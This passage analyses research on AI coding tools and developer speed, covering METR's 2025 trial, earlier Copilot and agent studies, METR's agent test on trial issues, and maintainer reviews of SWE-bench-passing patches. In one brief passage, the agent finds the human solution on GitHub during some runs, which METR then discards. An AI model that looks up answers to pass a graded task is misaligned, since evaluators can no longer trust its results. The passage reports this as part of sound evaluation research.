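The developers may also not have gotten the models' best performance. Researchers call the work of getting it elicitation, which can involve better instructions, better software around the model or more computing. Becker says that METR puts a lot of effort into this when it runs benchmarks and lets its agents use many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Cursor usually generated no more than a few thousand tokens per request. Developers did use Cursor's strongest features, its agent on 55 percent of AI-allowed issues and its chat on 48 percent, but those features may not have matched what a benchmark agent could do with the same model.

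More computing could have made the output more reliable. Becker and colleagues suggest running many attempts in parallel and having a model choose the one most likely to be useful. If each attempt independently had a 40 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 87 percent of the time. If the model always picked a successful attempt when there was one, a developer could spend up to 52 minutes using AI on a 60-minute task and still break even on average, up from 24 minutes with a single attempt. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the model would sometimes choose wrongly and because attempts by one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

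METR leaves it unclear whether the AI tools' low token use contributed to the slowdown. Earlier experiments found that AI saved time even though their tools also used few tokens, so low token use can't explain why METR's result differed from theirs. It could still explain part of the gap between the trial and the benchmarks, where agents used many more tokens. The trial had no group of developers whose tool could use more tokens, so it can't show how large that part is.

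Extra computing would also have added to the waiting, and Denicola never had the patience for Cursor's more expensive "MAX" modes. The developers in the trial worked on one task at a time, and Cursor had made its agent the default mode only in February 2025. Denicola would now write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks that allowed AI, give them to separate agents at once, and review one agent's code while the others worked. An agent stuck for half an hour would then delay the developer very little, although someone would still have to check all nine results.

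## Trials in which AI help saved time

Most experiments before METR's trial had found that AI made programmers faster, so forecasters had good reason to expect it to save time. Those experiments differed from METR's in how well the programmers knew the code, where the tasks came from and how the researchers measured output.

### Three results from 2022 to 2024

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed. That group took 55.8 percent less time than the rest. Becker and colleagues object that the programmers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and that AI training data probably contains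 many similar programs. The programmers also didn't have to fit their work into existing code.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 full-time Google engineers a larger programming task in C++. They randomly assigned some engineers to work with code completion, a chat assistant and a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, while the rest had none of these. The engineers with AI were about 21 percent faster. However, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, note that the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the engineers' skill and familiarity with the task.

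*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three experiments that, unlike the previous two, involved developers' ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran them in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers in all. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access to Copilot months before everyone else, and the manufacturer invited teams to use it in random order over about six weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

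Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails to raise the share to 42.5 percent. A plain comparison of the groups would therefore understate the effect on people who used Copilot, so the researchers scaled it up:

```
effect on users = difference in output between the groups
                  ÷ difference in the share using Copilot
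```

For example, if access to Copilot raised a group's average output by 10 percent and led 40 percent of the group to use it, those users' gain was 25 percent. This assumes that access made no difference to people who never tried the tool.

By this method, Copilot users completed 26 percent more pull requests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. The estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. A simpler before-and-after comparison, which doesn't rely only on the random assignment, gave a combined gain of 6 percent. The 26 percent estimate leaves out a second Accenture experiment, which ended when the company laid off 42 percent of the participants. Including it lowers the estimate to 21 percent.

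The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests, but code at Accenture compiled successfully less often.

### Why output can rise without more work done

Completing 26 percent more pull requests in the same time would mean a 21 percent drop in time per pull request (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79), or -21% on METR's measure of change in completion time. This assumes that pull requests stayed the same size, but AI can change what they contain.

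A developer might spend three hours adding a date filter to a sales report and submit it as one pull request of 120 lines. With an agent, the same job might also take three hours, but the agent submits the database query, the button and the tests as separate pull requests. It also writes its own date-handling function, although the project already has one, and the total comes to 300 lines. Pull requests have tripled and lines of code have risen by 150 percent, but users get the same filter in the same time. METR's trial would have counted one issue and three hours either way.

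Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company, because teams have their own customs. *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a DX newsletter article, gives this some support. It describes research in which the gains were largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files. If developers were only splitting up their work, small pull requests should have increased the most. Larger pull requests could still contain wordier code.

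Measures of quality can have the same problem. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found that "smells", which are signs of poor design, fell by 6.7 percent per line of code in Java projects that had started using AI agents. This was because the projects had 12.8 percent more code, while the number of smells had hardly changed.

A fixed list of tasks has a drawback too, because it leaves out work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. One Microsoft developer split a huge test project into five files, a change they said they would never have attempted before. METR's method would not measure a benefit like this unless the developer had already planned the job.

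Researchers have not settled on a common measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes in their review of the field, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. A typical study used five of them.

### Coding agents in ordinary work

The largest studies of agents in developers' ordinary work compared people who adopted agents with people who didn't, rather than assigning the tools at random.

 

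Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands, in January 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged. The adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent), and the gain lasted through the four months of data. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up start date in October 2025, they found no effect, as they should have. Microsoft engineers already had older Copilot tools, so the 24 percent is a gain over earlier AI tools rather than over working without AI.

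The same engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more when they used it on five or more. Some of this probably reflects how much coding they had to do, because an engineer who spends two days in meetings uses the agent less and merges less. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

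Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, since many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. For agents that work alongside a developer, the size of the gain depended heavily on what the researchers counted:

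| Outcome | Change after adopting an agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Releases of finished software | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights on the two, chosen here for simplicity, the formula for one stage of production is:

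```
output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code from 1 to 2 raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. But wordier code would also make lines of code rise faster than releases, even without a bottleneck. The researchers had only indirect evidence of quality, such as app ratings and downloads. They found more new apps in major app stores but no increase in total use of new apps.

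Other results are mixed. LeadDev reports a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39 percent more pull requests, and the rate of fixes or reverted changes didn't rise. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source projects added about 29 percent more lines of code after adopting Cursor. The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months, while the increase in code complexity lasted longer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cite a randomized trial at a large company that found no significant change in merged pull requests, and a study of 39 developers whose number of commits didn't change over two years.

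### Costs in upkeep and understanding

Experiments with set tasks avoid the problem of changing outcomes, and some also measure what happens after the code is finished. In late 2024, Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. The median time was 30.7 percent lower with AI, but the researchers treat this comparison as observational. They then randomly assigned the finished code to new participants, who extended it without AI. Code written with AI took about as long to extend as code written without it, and the extended code was about as good. The two stages had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professionals, but a single extension can't show whether problems build up over years.

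Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers had to use Trio, a Python library that was new to them. The group with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, that group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand. The assistant could write the correct code at any time, but some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The four people who gave the whole job to the assistant finished fastest.

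*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page, using either the agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less. When both groups then had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group's advantage largely disappeared. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how much time an agent saves compared with working alone.

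### Does familiarity explain the difference?

| Study | Result with AI | Did people know the code? | Real work? | Outcome fixed in advance? | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 19% more time | Yes, very well | Yes | Yes | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time | No existing code | No | Yes | Early Copilot |
| Paradis and colleagues | About 21% faster | Varied | No | Yes | Completion, smart paste and chat |
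| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests | Probably, in most cases | Yes | No | Copilot of 2022–2023 |
| Borg and colleagues | 31% less time | No | No | Yes | Assistants of late 2024 |
| Anthropic | No significant saving | No, a new library | No | Yes | Chat assistant |
| Balepur and colleagues | Faster and more accurate than with a limited chatbot | Starter files only | No | Yes | Agent using GPT-4.1 |
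| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 24% more merged pull requests | Probably, in most cases | Yes | No | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, early 2026 |
| Demirer and colleagues | 65% more pull requests, 20% more releases | Probably, in most cases | Yes | No | Agents, up to 2026 |

Developers' familiarity with the code may explain why the results differed. The clearest time savings on fixed tasks came from people working on code that was new to them, whereas METR's developers knew their projects well and lost time. In METR's trial, the slowdown was also larger on the kinds of issue developers knew best. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, although inexperience can mean weaker skills as well as less knowledge of a particular project.

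The effect of familiarity is hard to isolate because it varies together with other features of the studies. The studies that found gains among people who probably knew the code counted output that AI can change. Where people saved time on a fixed outcome, the researchers had set the task themselves. METR's trial is the only one in the table with both real work and a fixed outcome, so its different result could also come from the review standards or size of real projects, or from how the researchers measured time.

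Some results fit poorly with the idea that AI helps less on code developers already know. The engineers in Anthropic's trial were new to the library and still saved little time, though they knew a quiz was coming and may have slowed down to learn. At Microsoft, engineers who had been at the company for 5 to 15 years merged about 21 percent more pull requests when they used agents three days a week, and those with shorter or longer careers there gained even more. Years at a company are only a rough guide to how well someone knows a particular piece of code, so the Microsoft result is weak evidence against the idea.

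The type of tool could matter as much as the strength of the model. A developer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second or two, but a failed request to an agent wastes the time spent writing the prompt, waiting and checking the result. Early Copilot could therefore save time even with a model much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer agents fail less often, which also makes the comparison with 2026 studies uneven. In METR's later trial, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, even though they still knew their projects.

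Familiarity with a project probably reduces the time AI can save, but these studies can't show by how much, or whether the effect was large enough to turn a speedup into a slowdown. A direct test would have the same developers work on real issues, all defined in advance, from their own project and from one they had never seen, with AI randomly allowed on half of each set.

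## The trial's own tasks given to an agent, August 2025

In August 2025, a month after the trial's results came out, METR tested more directly whether benchmarks overstate what models can do, which trials with different people, tasks and outcomes can't show. It gave an AI agent some of the issues that developers had completed in the trial, each with a human solution and a record of the time it took. METR graded the agent's work twice, once with the projects' own tests and once by reading it as a reviewer would.

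Becker and colleagues had mentioned early signs of the result in the trial paper. They wrote that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of an issue right but tended to leave out documentation and tests and break formatting rules.

### The issues, the agent and the reviewers

METR took 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, the JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library of about 100,000 lines that generates inputs for testing other programs. METR needed human-written tests for grading, so it kept only issues whose original author had written some, and it started with those that had taken people the least time. The 18 issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and averaged 1.3 hours.

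For each issue, METR restored the project to its state before the human fix and installed its dependencies so the agent could start immediately. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, with tools for viewing, searching and editing files and for running Python and shell commands. METR's staff read all the issues and judged that someone from outside the projects could solve them, because both projects discuss their work publicly.

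METR instructed the agent to search the project for context, solve the issue, test the solution, run any formatting checks and submit a pull request with evidence that the change worked. METR did not mention documentation or ask for new tests in the project's own style. The agent never saw the human's tests, but it had internet access, and in several runs it found the human's pull request on GitHub. METR threw out those runs, read all the other runs on the same issues, and threw out a few more for the same reason.

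A run passed if its code passed every test from the human's pull request. METR then picked one run per issue at random but had time to review only 15 of the 18. The reviewers, who worked at METR and had not written the original fixes, compared each of the agent's pull requests with the human one and looked for five kinds of failure. A pull request counted as mergeable only if it had none.

### No pull request was ready to merge

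Across all the runs, the agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 57 percent. Four of the 15 runs that METR reviewed had passed, but the reviewers judged none of the 15 mergeable.

| Kind of failure | What it means | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The main logic is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
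| Test coverage | Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation | Key documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting | The code breaks rules on layout or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | The code is wordy, fragile or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed no documentation. Every pull request had at least three of the five problems, nine had at least four, and three had all five.

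A reviewer who ignored documentation, formatting and style would still have rejected all 15 pull requests. Fourteen lacked adequate tests, and the other had failed the human's tests because its main logic was wrong. Fussiness about layout is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But this conclusion depends heavily on the agent's failure to write good tests, and the instructions had not clearly asked for them.

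Apart from problems with core functionality, problems were about as common in passing runs as in failing ones. METR takes this as a sign that passing the tests is weak evidence of quality in other respects, but notes that the sample is small. Only four runs passed, so each one changes that group's percentages by 25 points.

The tests also missed a fault they should have caught, in the core functionality of one of the four passing runs, even though METR describes the projects' test coverage as generally excellent.

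### The same function written twice

In one of the passing runs, the agent wrote the stdlib function that extracts part of a text without splitting emoji. A test with a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand shows how the two versions work. JavaScript stores the tulip and the pizza as two units each and the hand, which has a skin tone, as four. The test asks for everything from position 1 up to but not including position 2, counting from zero, and the right answer is the pizza. A program that counted units instead of symbols would return only the second of the tulip's two units.

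The human's version calls an existing standard library function, `numGraphemeClusters`, to count the symbols. It then steps through the text one symbol at a time and copies those in the requested range. Here it skips the tulip, copies the pizza and stops.

The agent's version first lists the boundaries between symbols, which fall at units 2 and 4 in this text. It then cuts the text once, from unit 2 to unit 4, and gets the pizza symbol. Both versions also accept negative positions, which count from the end. METR judged the two versions functionally identical.

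A maintainer would still have reasons to object to the agent's code. It is about twice as long, partly because the agent wrote its own helper function instead of using stdlib's existing one. It begins with three input type checks that METR calls redundant. It also has a special case for texts with zero symbols, which can never apply because the agent counts symbols as the number of breaks plus one. None of this affects users, but it would give the project more code to maintain. The reviewer also found problems with the tests, documentation and formatting, and estimated that fixing everything would take 15 minutes.

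Another stdlib task was to add a function, `forEach`, that applies a given operation to each element of a list. The agent's function returned the list and skipped empty slots, while the human's returned nothing and didn't skip them. The issue doesn't specify either behavior and the six tests don't check them, so both versions passed. METR's reviewer couldn't say which was right. The agent's pull request again had poor tests, documentation and formatting, and would take an estimated 30 minutes to fix.

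In one Hypothesis task, the agent narrowly failed the tests. Python programmers can give a type of data a second name, called an alias, and the task was to make Hypothesis generate examples from an alias. Users can also register their own recipe for generating examples of a type. The human's code first checks whether the user has registered a recipe for the alias, but the agent's code always uses the underlying type, so it failed the two tests that register a recipe. METR estimated that the whole pull request needed 20 minutes of repair. That is less than the `forEach` code needed, yet a benchmark would give the `forEach` run full credit for passing its tests and this one none.

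### What zero out of 15 can show

The agent might still produce a mergeable pull request some of the time. If it did so one time in five, the chance of finding none in 15 reviews would be about 3.5 percent (0.8 to the power 15). The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 22 percent. METR first published a chart with an interval from zero to zero, then replaced the chart the next day and called that interval incorrect.

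How much a benchmark overstates ability depends on the share of passing patches that a maintainer could merge. Only four runs produced passing patches, and none of those could be merged. If the true share were 60 percent, four failures in a row would still happen 2.6 percent of the time, so the data fit any share from zero to about 60 percent. That range includes the result of METR's larger study of March 2026, in which maintainers would have merged roughly half of the test-passing patches. A true share of one half would produce four failures in a row one time in 16.

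The 15 pull requests also have limited variety, because at least 12 came from stdlib. That project has one set of rules for tests, documentation and layout, so an agent that misses a rule on one issue will probably miss it again on the next.

The number of problems in each pull request is better evidence of a low success rate than the fact that none were mergeable. If a fifth of the agent's pull requests were mergeable, some of the rest should have been near misses, but every one that METR reviewed had at least three kinds of failure. The true rate of mergeable pull requests for this agent on these projects was probably well below 22 percent.

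### Repair time against time without AI

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 pull requests and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The 11 that had failed must then have averaged about 48 minutes:

```
(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11 = 526 / 11 ≈ 48
```

The maintainers had taken 78 minutes on average. By these estimates, a developer who started from the agent's pull request would save 36 minutes, or 46 percent of the time, although none of the pull requests was mergeable. The economists in METR's survey had predicted a smaller saving from AI. Starting from a pull request that had passed the tests would save 52 minutes.

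The need for repairs therefore explains a smaller gain, but not a loss. Someone who took a passing test to mean the work was finished would expect to save all 78 minutes, and repairs reduce that saving by a third. To match the trial's 19 percent slowdown, a 78-minute issue would have to take 93 minutes, so the developer would have to spend another 51 minutes on things the repair estimate leaves out.

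METR's estimate of the time needed to make the agent's pull requests mergeable leaves out a good deal of the developer's time. The developer first has to describe the task, wait for the agent, and then look for faults. Finding faults was easier for METR's reviewers because they had the finished human solution. A developer working on a new issue has neither that solution nor hidden tests to show that the main logic is wrong, as it was in 12 of the 15 pull requests. The estimate also assumes that the developer always repairs the agent's work, but developers in the trial sometimes gave up on the AI's output and started again by hand. The maintainers' 78 minutes also include any changes they made after another person's review, while METR estimated only the time needed to reach a mergeable state.

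The 78 minutes are also not quite a measure of work without AI, because the trial allowed AI on about half of all issues. If half of these 18 issues took 19 percent longer as a result, the average without AI would be about 71 minutes. The developer would then have 29 minutes, instead of 36, for everything the estimate leaves out.

Averages also hide the difference between short and long issues. If an issue takes 20 minutes without AI, even a 15-minute repair leaves only five minutes to write the prompt, wait and find the faults. A four-hour issue leaves far more time, though its repair would probably take longer too. The trial's developers had to list issues of two hours or less, which made it harder for AI to save time.

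It is unclear whether the missing items add up to 51 minutes. In the trial's screen recordings, waiting for output and reviewing and cleaning it took about 13 percent of the time, or 12 minutes of a 93-minute issue, and the repair estimate already includes some of that cleaning. The rest would have to come from prompting, debugging and abandoned attempts. Alternatively, the calculation may not match how the developers worked. The agent in this experiment did whole issues alone, while the developers worked alongside Cursor and could ask for help with any part of an issue. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) names Cursor logs and screen recordings as the kind of data that could show how people spend this time.

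METR calls the repair times very rough and subjective. Maintainers might have fixed the code faster than METR's reviewers expected, since they know their project's rules well. They might also have found more to fix, because METR's five categories cover only the most obvious problems.

### Does 38 percent match the time horizon?

METR also concluded from the pass rate that the trial's issues were no harder for the model than benchmark tasks of similar length, as long as only the core logic counts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an even chance of completing a benchmark task that takes a person about an hour. On issues from the trial that averaged 1.3 hours, it passed the tests 38 percent of the time. The pass rate should have been much lower if those issues had been much harder for the model than the benchmark tasks. METR suggests that the slowdown may instead have come from the work that tests don't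 grade.

The match is looser than it looks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the time-horizon formula in a form that turns a success rate *p* into a task length:

```
length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
```

With a horizon *h* of 60 minutes and a β of 1, which fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve predicts a 38 percent success rate on a 98-minute task. That is reasonably close to 78 minutes. But the confidence interval for the pass rate, 19 to 57 percent, corresponds to task lengths from 45 minutes to more than four hours. The curve is also based on little data in this range, where *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 benchmark tasks.

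The average issue length also predicts the average success rate poorly, because short issues raise the rate more than long ones lower it. Issues of 20, 60 and 154 minutes average 78 minutes. The curve gives them success rates of 75, 50 and 28 percent, which average 51 percent, but it gives a single 78-minute issue 43 percent. The agent may therefore have done somewhat worse than the curve predicts, though 51 percent is still inside the interval.

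In a footnote, METR adds that the trial's issues might have been easier than benchmark tasks of the same length, because maintainers who knew the code set the times for the trial, while newcomers set them for the benchmark. This reasoning seems backwards. A job that takes a maintainer 78 minutes would take a newcomer longer, so it would count as a longer, harder task on the benchmark's scale, and the agent should have done worse than the curve predicts for 78 minutes.

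The agent's 38 percent was still close to the curve's 43 percent, which supports METR's view that the issues were not unusually hard for the model. The choice of issues probably helped the agent. The stdlib issue about splitting text, for example, gives the function's name and arguments and links to a similar function, so a newcomer could write the core code knowing little about the project's history.

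Researchers at METR disagree about how realistic the benchmark tasks are. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who co-wrote the trial paper, describes a colleague who would not call any of the tasks messy. A program grades them all, and the instructions explain what to do, whereas much of the difficulty in real work is finding out what to do. The August experiment tested only the effect of automatic grading, because METR had chosen clearly described issues. Rein said METR was still trying to explain the gap between the benchmarks and the trial.

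### Strict projects and a single attempt

Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and they need strict rules on tests and documentation to stay manageable. METR expects agents would do better by the same five criteria in projects with looser standards. An earlier experiment supports this. When Kwa and colleagues gave three older models issues from an internal METR project, the project's maintainers graded the results by hand, giving full marks to code they could merge unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five attempts at one task, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on another. But all three models scored zero or almost zero on four of the six tasks.

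Choosing only issues with good human-written tests probably favored the agent, because such issues tend to have a clearer goal. The 38 percent pass rate may therefore be higher than the agent would have achieved across all the trial's issues.

METR also did little to improve the agent's performance. It spent a few hours on the instructions, used a basic scaffold and didn't run several attempts in parallel and choose the best. METR suggests that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might close part of the gap. That is uncertain, because the instructions already told the agent to run any formatting checks, and 11 of the 15 pull requests still had formatting problems.

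The agent also got no feedback. A developer could have told it that it had forgotten the documentation and let it try again, and METR notes that each failure might be easy to fix this way. That would cut some of the estimated repair time to the time it takes to write a sentence and wait, although someone would still have to notice each fault.

METR leaves open whether later models would still fail in these ways. The agent made partial progress on tests and documentation, and METR thinks these skills could be improving as fast as the ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point. Much of the recent progress came from training models on tasks that a program can grade. Progress on qualities that a program can't grade may depend on whether a language model can judge them well enough for its judgments to be used in training. Documentation and tidy code might also matter less in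 projects run mostly by AI, but METR considers this somewhat unlikely because both become more useful as a project grows.

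## Maintainers review test-passing patches, March 2026

METR's August 2025 experiment had two obvious weaknesses. METR's own staff reviewed the pull requests, and they read only four that had passed the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR recruited maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, and showed them hundreds of patches, most of which had passed. Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who led the 2025 trial, ran the study with Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

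### Four reviewers and 296 patches

The four maintainers answered cold emails. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models did about as well on the tests for those 95 issues as on the tests for all 500, so the sample is not unusually easy or hard.

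The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models:

| Model | Released | Test-passing patches on the 95 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 |

These add up to 265. Maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, which appears to account for the total of 296.

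METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any other pull request. They worked in waves and saw the same issue again only in later waves. This repetition could have made them harsher or more lenient, but METR found no sign of either.

METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. It mixed in 47 golden patches (the original human fixes) and said only that people had written some of the code. Some maintainers may have guessed anyway, since AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old fix.

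For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress toward being mergeable from 0 to 100 percent. Maintainers also recorded how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves. METR's report doesn't analyze those times, which would show most directly whether a patch saves a maintainer any work.

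### Why a merge rate of 34 percent counts as 50

The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the golden patches, or about 32 of 47. All 47 had previously been merged, so a rejection in the study doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34 percent of issues gets a corrected score of 50 percent, meaning it did half as well as the human fixes under the same review. Test scores stay the same because all the golden patches pass the tests.

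| Average over the five models | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between test score and merge rate | 24.2 points | 34.9 points |
| Merge rate across all issues | about 33% | about 23% |
| Share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge | about 58% | about 39% |

METR reports the two gaps. The other rows follow from them, because the gaps differ only in the division by 0.68. If *a* is the average test score and *m* the uncorrected merge rate:

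```
a − m        = 34.9
a − m / 0.68 = 24.2
so m ≈ 22.7 and a ≈ 57.6
```

METR says "roughly half" of test-passing patches are unmergeable even after the correction. The rejected share works out to about 42 percent with the correction and 61 percent without it. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the uncorrected figures.

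### Is it fair to divide by 68 percent?

The division is exactly right under two assumptions. Maintainers must accept 68 percent of the AI patches that are good enough to merge, as they did with the human ones, and they must never accept a bad one. The second assumption is doubtful, because a reviewer who sometimes turns down good code will sometimes let bad code through. Let *f* be the chance that a maintainer accepts a patch that should fail:

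```
true share of good patches = (accepted share − f) / (0.68 − f)
```

Maintainers accepted 39.4 percent of the patches. If they never accept a bad patch (*f* = 0), the true share of good patches is 58 percent. That share falls to 51 percent if they wrongly accept one bad patch in ten, and to 40 percent if they accept one in five. By this reasoning, a correction that assumes *f* is zero overstates the models' performance.

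Other considerations suggest the opposite. The golden patches had already passed review, after any revisions, so most were probably well above the standard for acceptance. A model's first attempt is more likely to be close to that standard, where a strict or tired reviewer makes the most difference. Some maintainers may also have recognized golden patches and approved them with little scrutiny, in which case the maintainers would have accepted fewer than 68 percent of equally good but unfamiliar patches.

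Most of the rejected golden patches were close to mergeable. On average, maintainers rated the golden patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable, and about 85 percent of them were rated at least 80 percent. This fits METR's view that reviewers differ over the last details. It also suggests that some of the 32 percent rejection rate reflects higher standards today, or missing context about an old issue, rather than chance. The AI patches faced the same standards and lacked the same context, so a correction is still reasonable.

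The small control group is a weaker point. The maintainers accepted 32 of its 47 golden patches, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.54 instead of 0.68 would shrink the average gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 0.80 would widen it to about 29. The gap would disappear only if the maintainers had accepted golden patches at the same rate as AI ones, or about 18 of the 47.

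Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers always take a more subjective view than a machine, and that good or bad style is a matter of their opinion. That is true, but the golden patches went through the same subjective review and did much better.

### Patches that fail the tests but deserve to be merged

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. The check was small, and METR didn't choose the patches at random.

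OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks (16 percent), which makes the assumption seem less safe. Suppose a model wrote a correct patch for every faulty task but failed the tests each time, and maintainers would have merged those patches at the usual corrected rate of 58 percent. Counting those patches would raise the model's merge rate by about 9.5 points and shrink the gap from 24 points to about 15. The real effect must be smaller, because models don't solve every faulty task and sometimes pass the faulty tests.

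### Why maintainers sent patches back

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs ("core functionality"), because it broke other code, or because of its quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. METR shows the mix changing from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would have merged many more of its patches. But they also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
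- Claude Opus 4 barely improved on the merge rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and lost out only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained mostly by writing better code than Claude Opus 4.
- GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 but was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The faults in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches are the most relevant to the 2025 trial because it was the most common model there. Developers can quickly spot needless comments and style errors, but bugs that the tests miss take careful reading to find, or turn up later when they are harder to fix.

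*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that also found incorrect patches among those that passed tests. In one, which covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8 percent of passing patches were incorrect. In the other, 12.75 percent of 251 patches from an older GPT-4 agent were incorrect but still passed. If 7.8 percent of METR's 265 passing patches were incorrect, that would explain only about 21 of the roughly 160 rejections by maintainers, and most of the rest would have to have another cause. The comparison is loose because the systems differ and a maintainer may call a fix incomplete where a researcher would call it correct.

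Maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. Ritter takes this as a sign that test-passing patches generally work for the project, and adds that the remaining rejections may point to thin tests.

### Conditions that helped the models and conditions that hurt them

METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because no one had told the agents to write any. Missing tests would be a common reason for requesting changes in a real review, as they were for all four passing patches in August 2025. METR also deleted leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers that the code had passed an automated grader, which may have reassured them. A model that remembered a fix from its training data could also have submitted code that the project had already approved.

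Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage. Each model had one attempt and got no reviewer feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a change until the maintainer is satisfied. METR also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so maintainers saw formatting errors that an author would normally have fixed before review. The missing checks could sometimes have helped a model, since a reviewer without test results can overlook a breakage.

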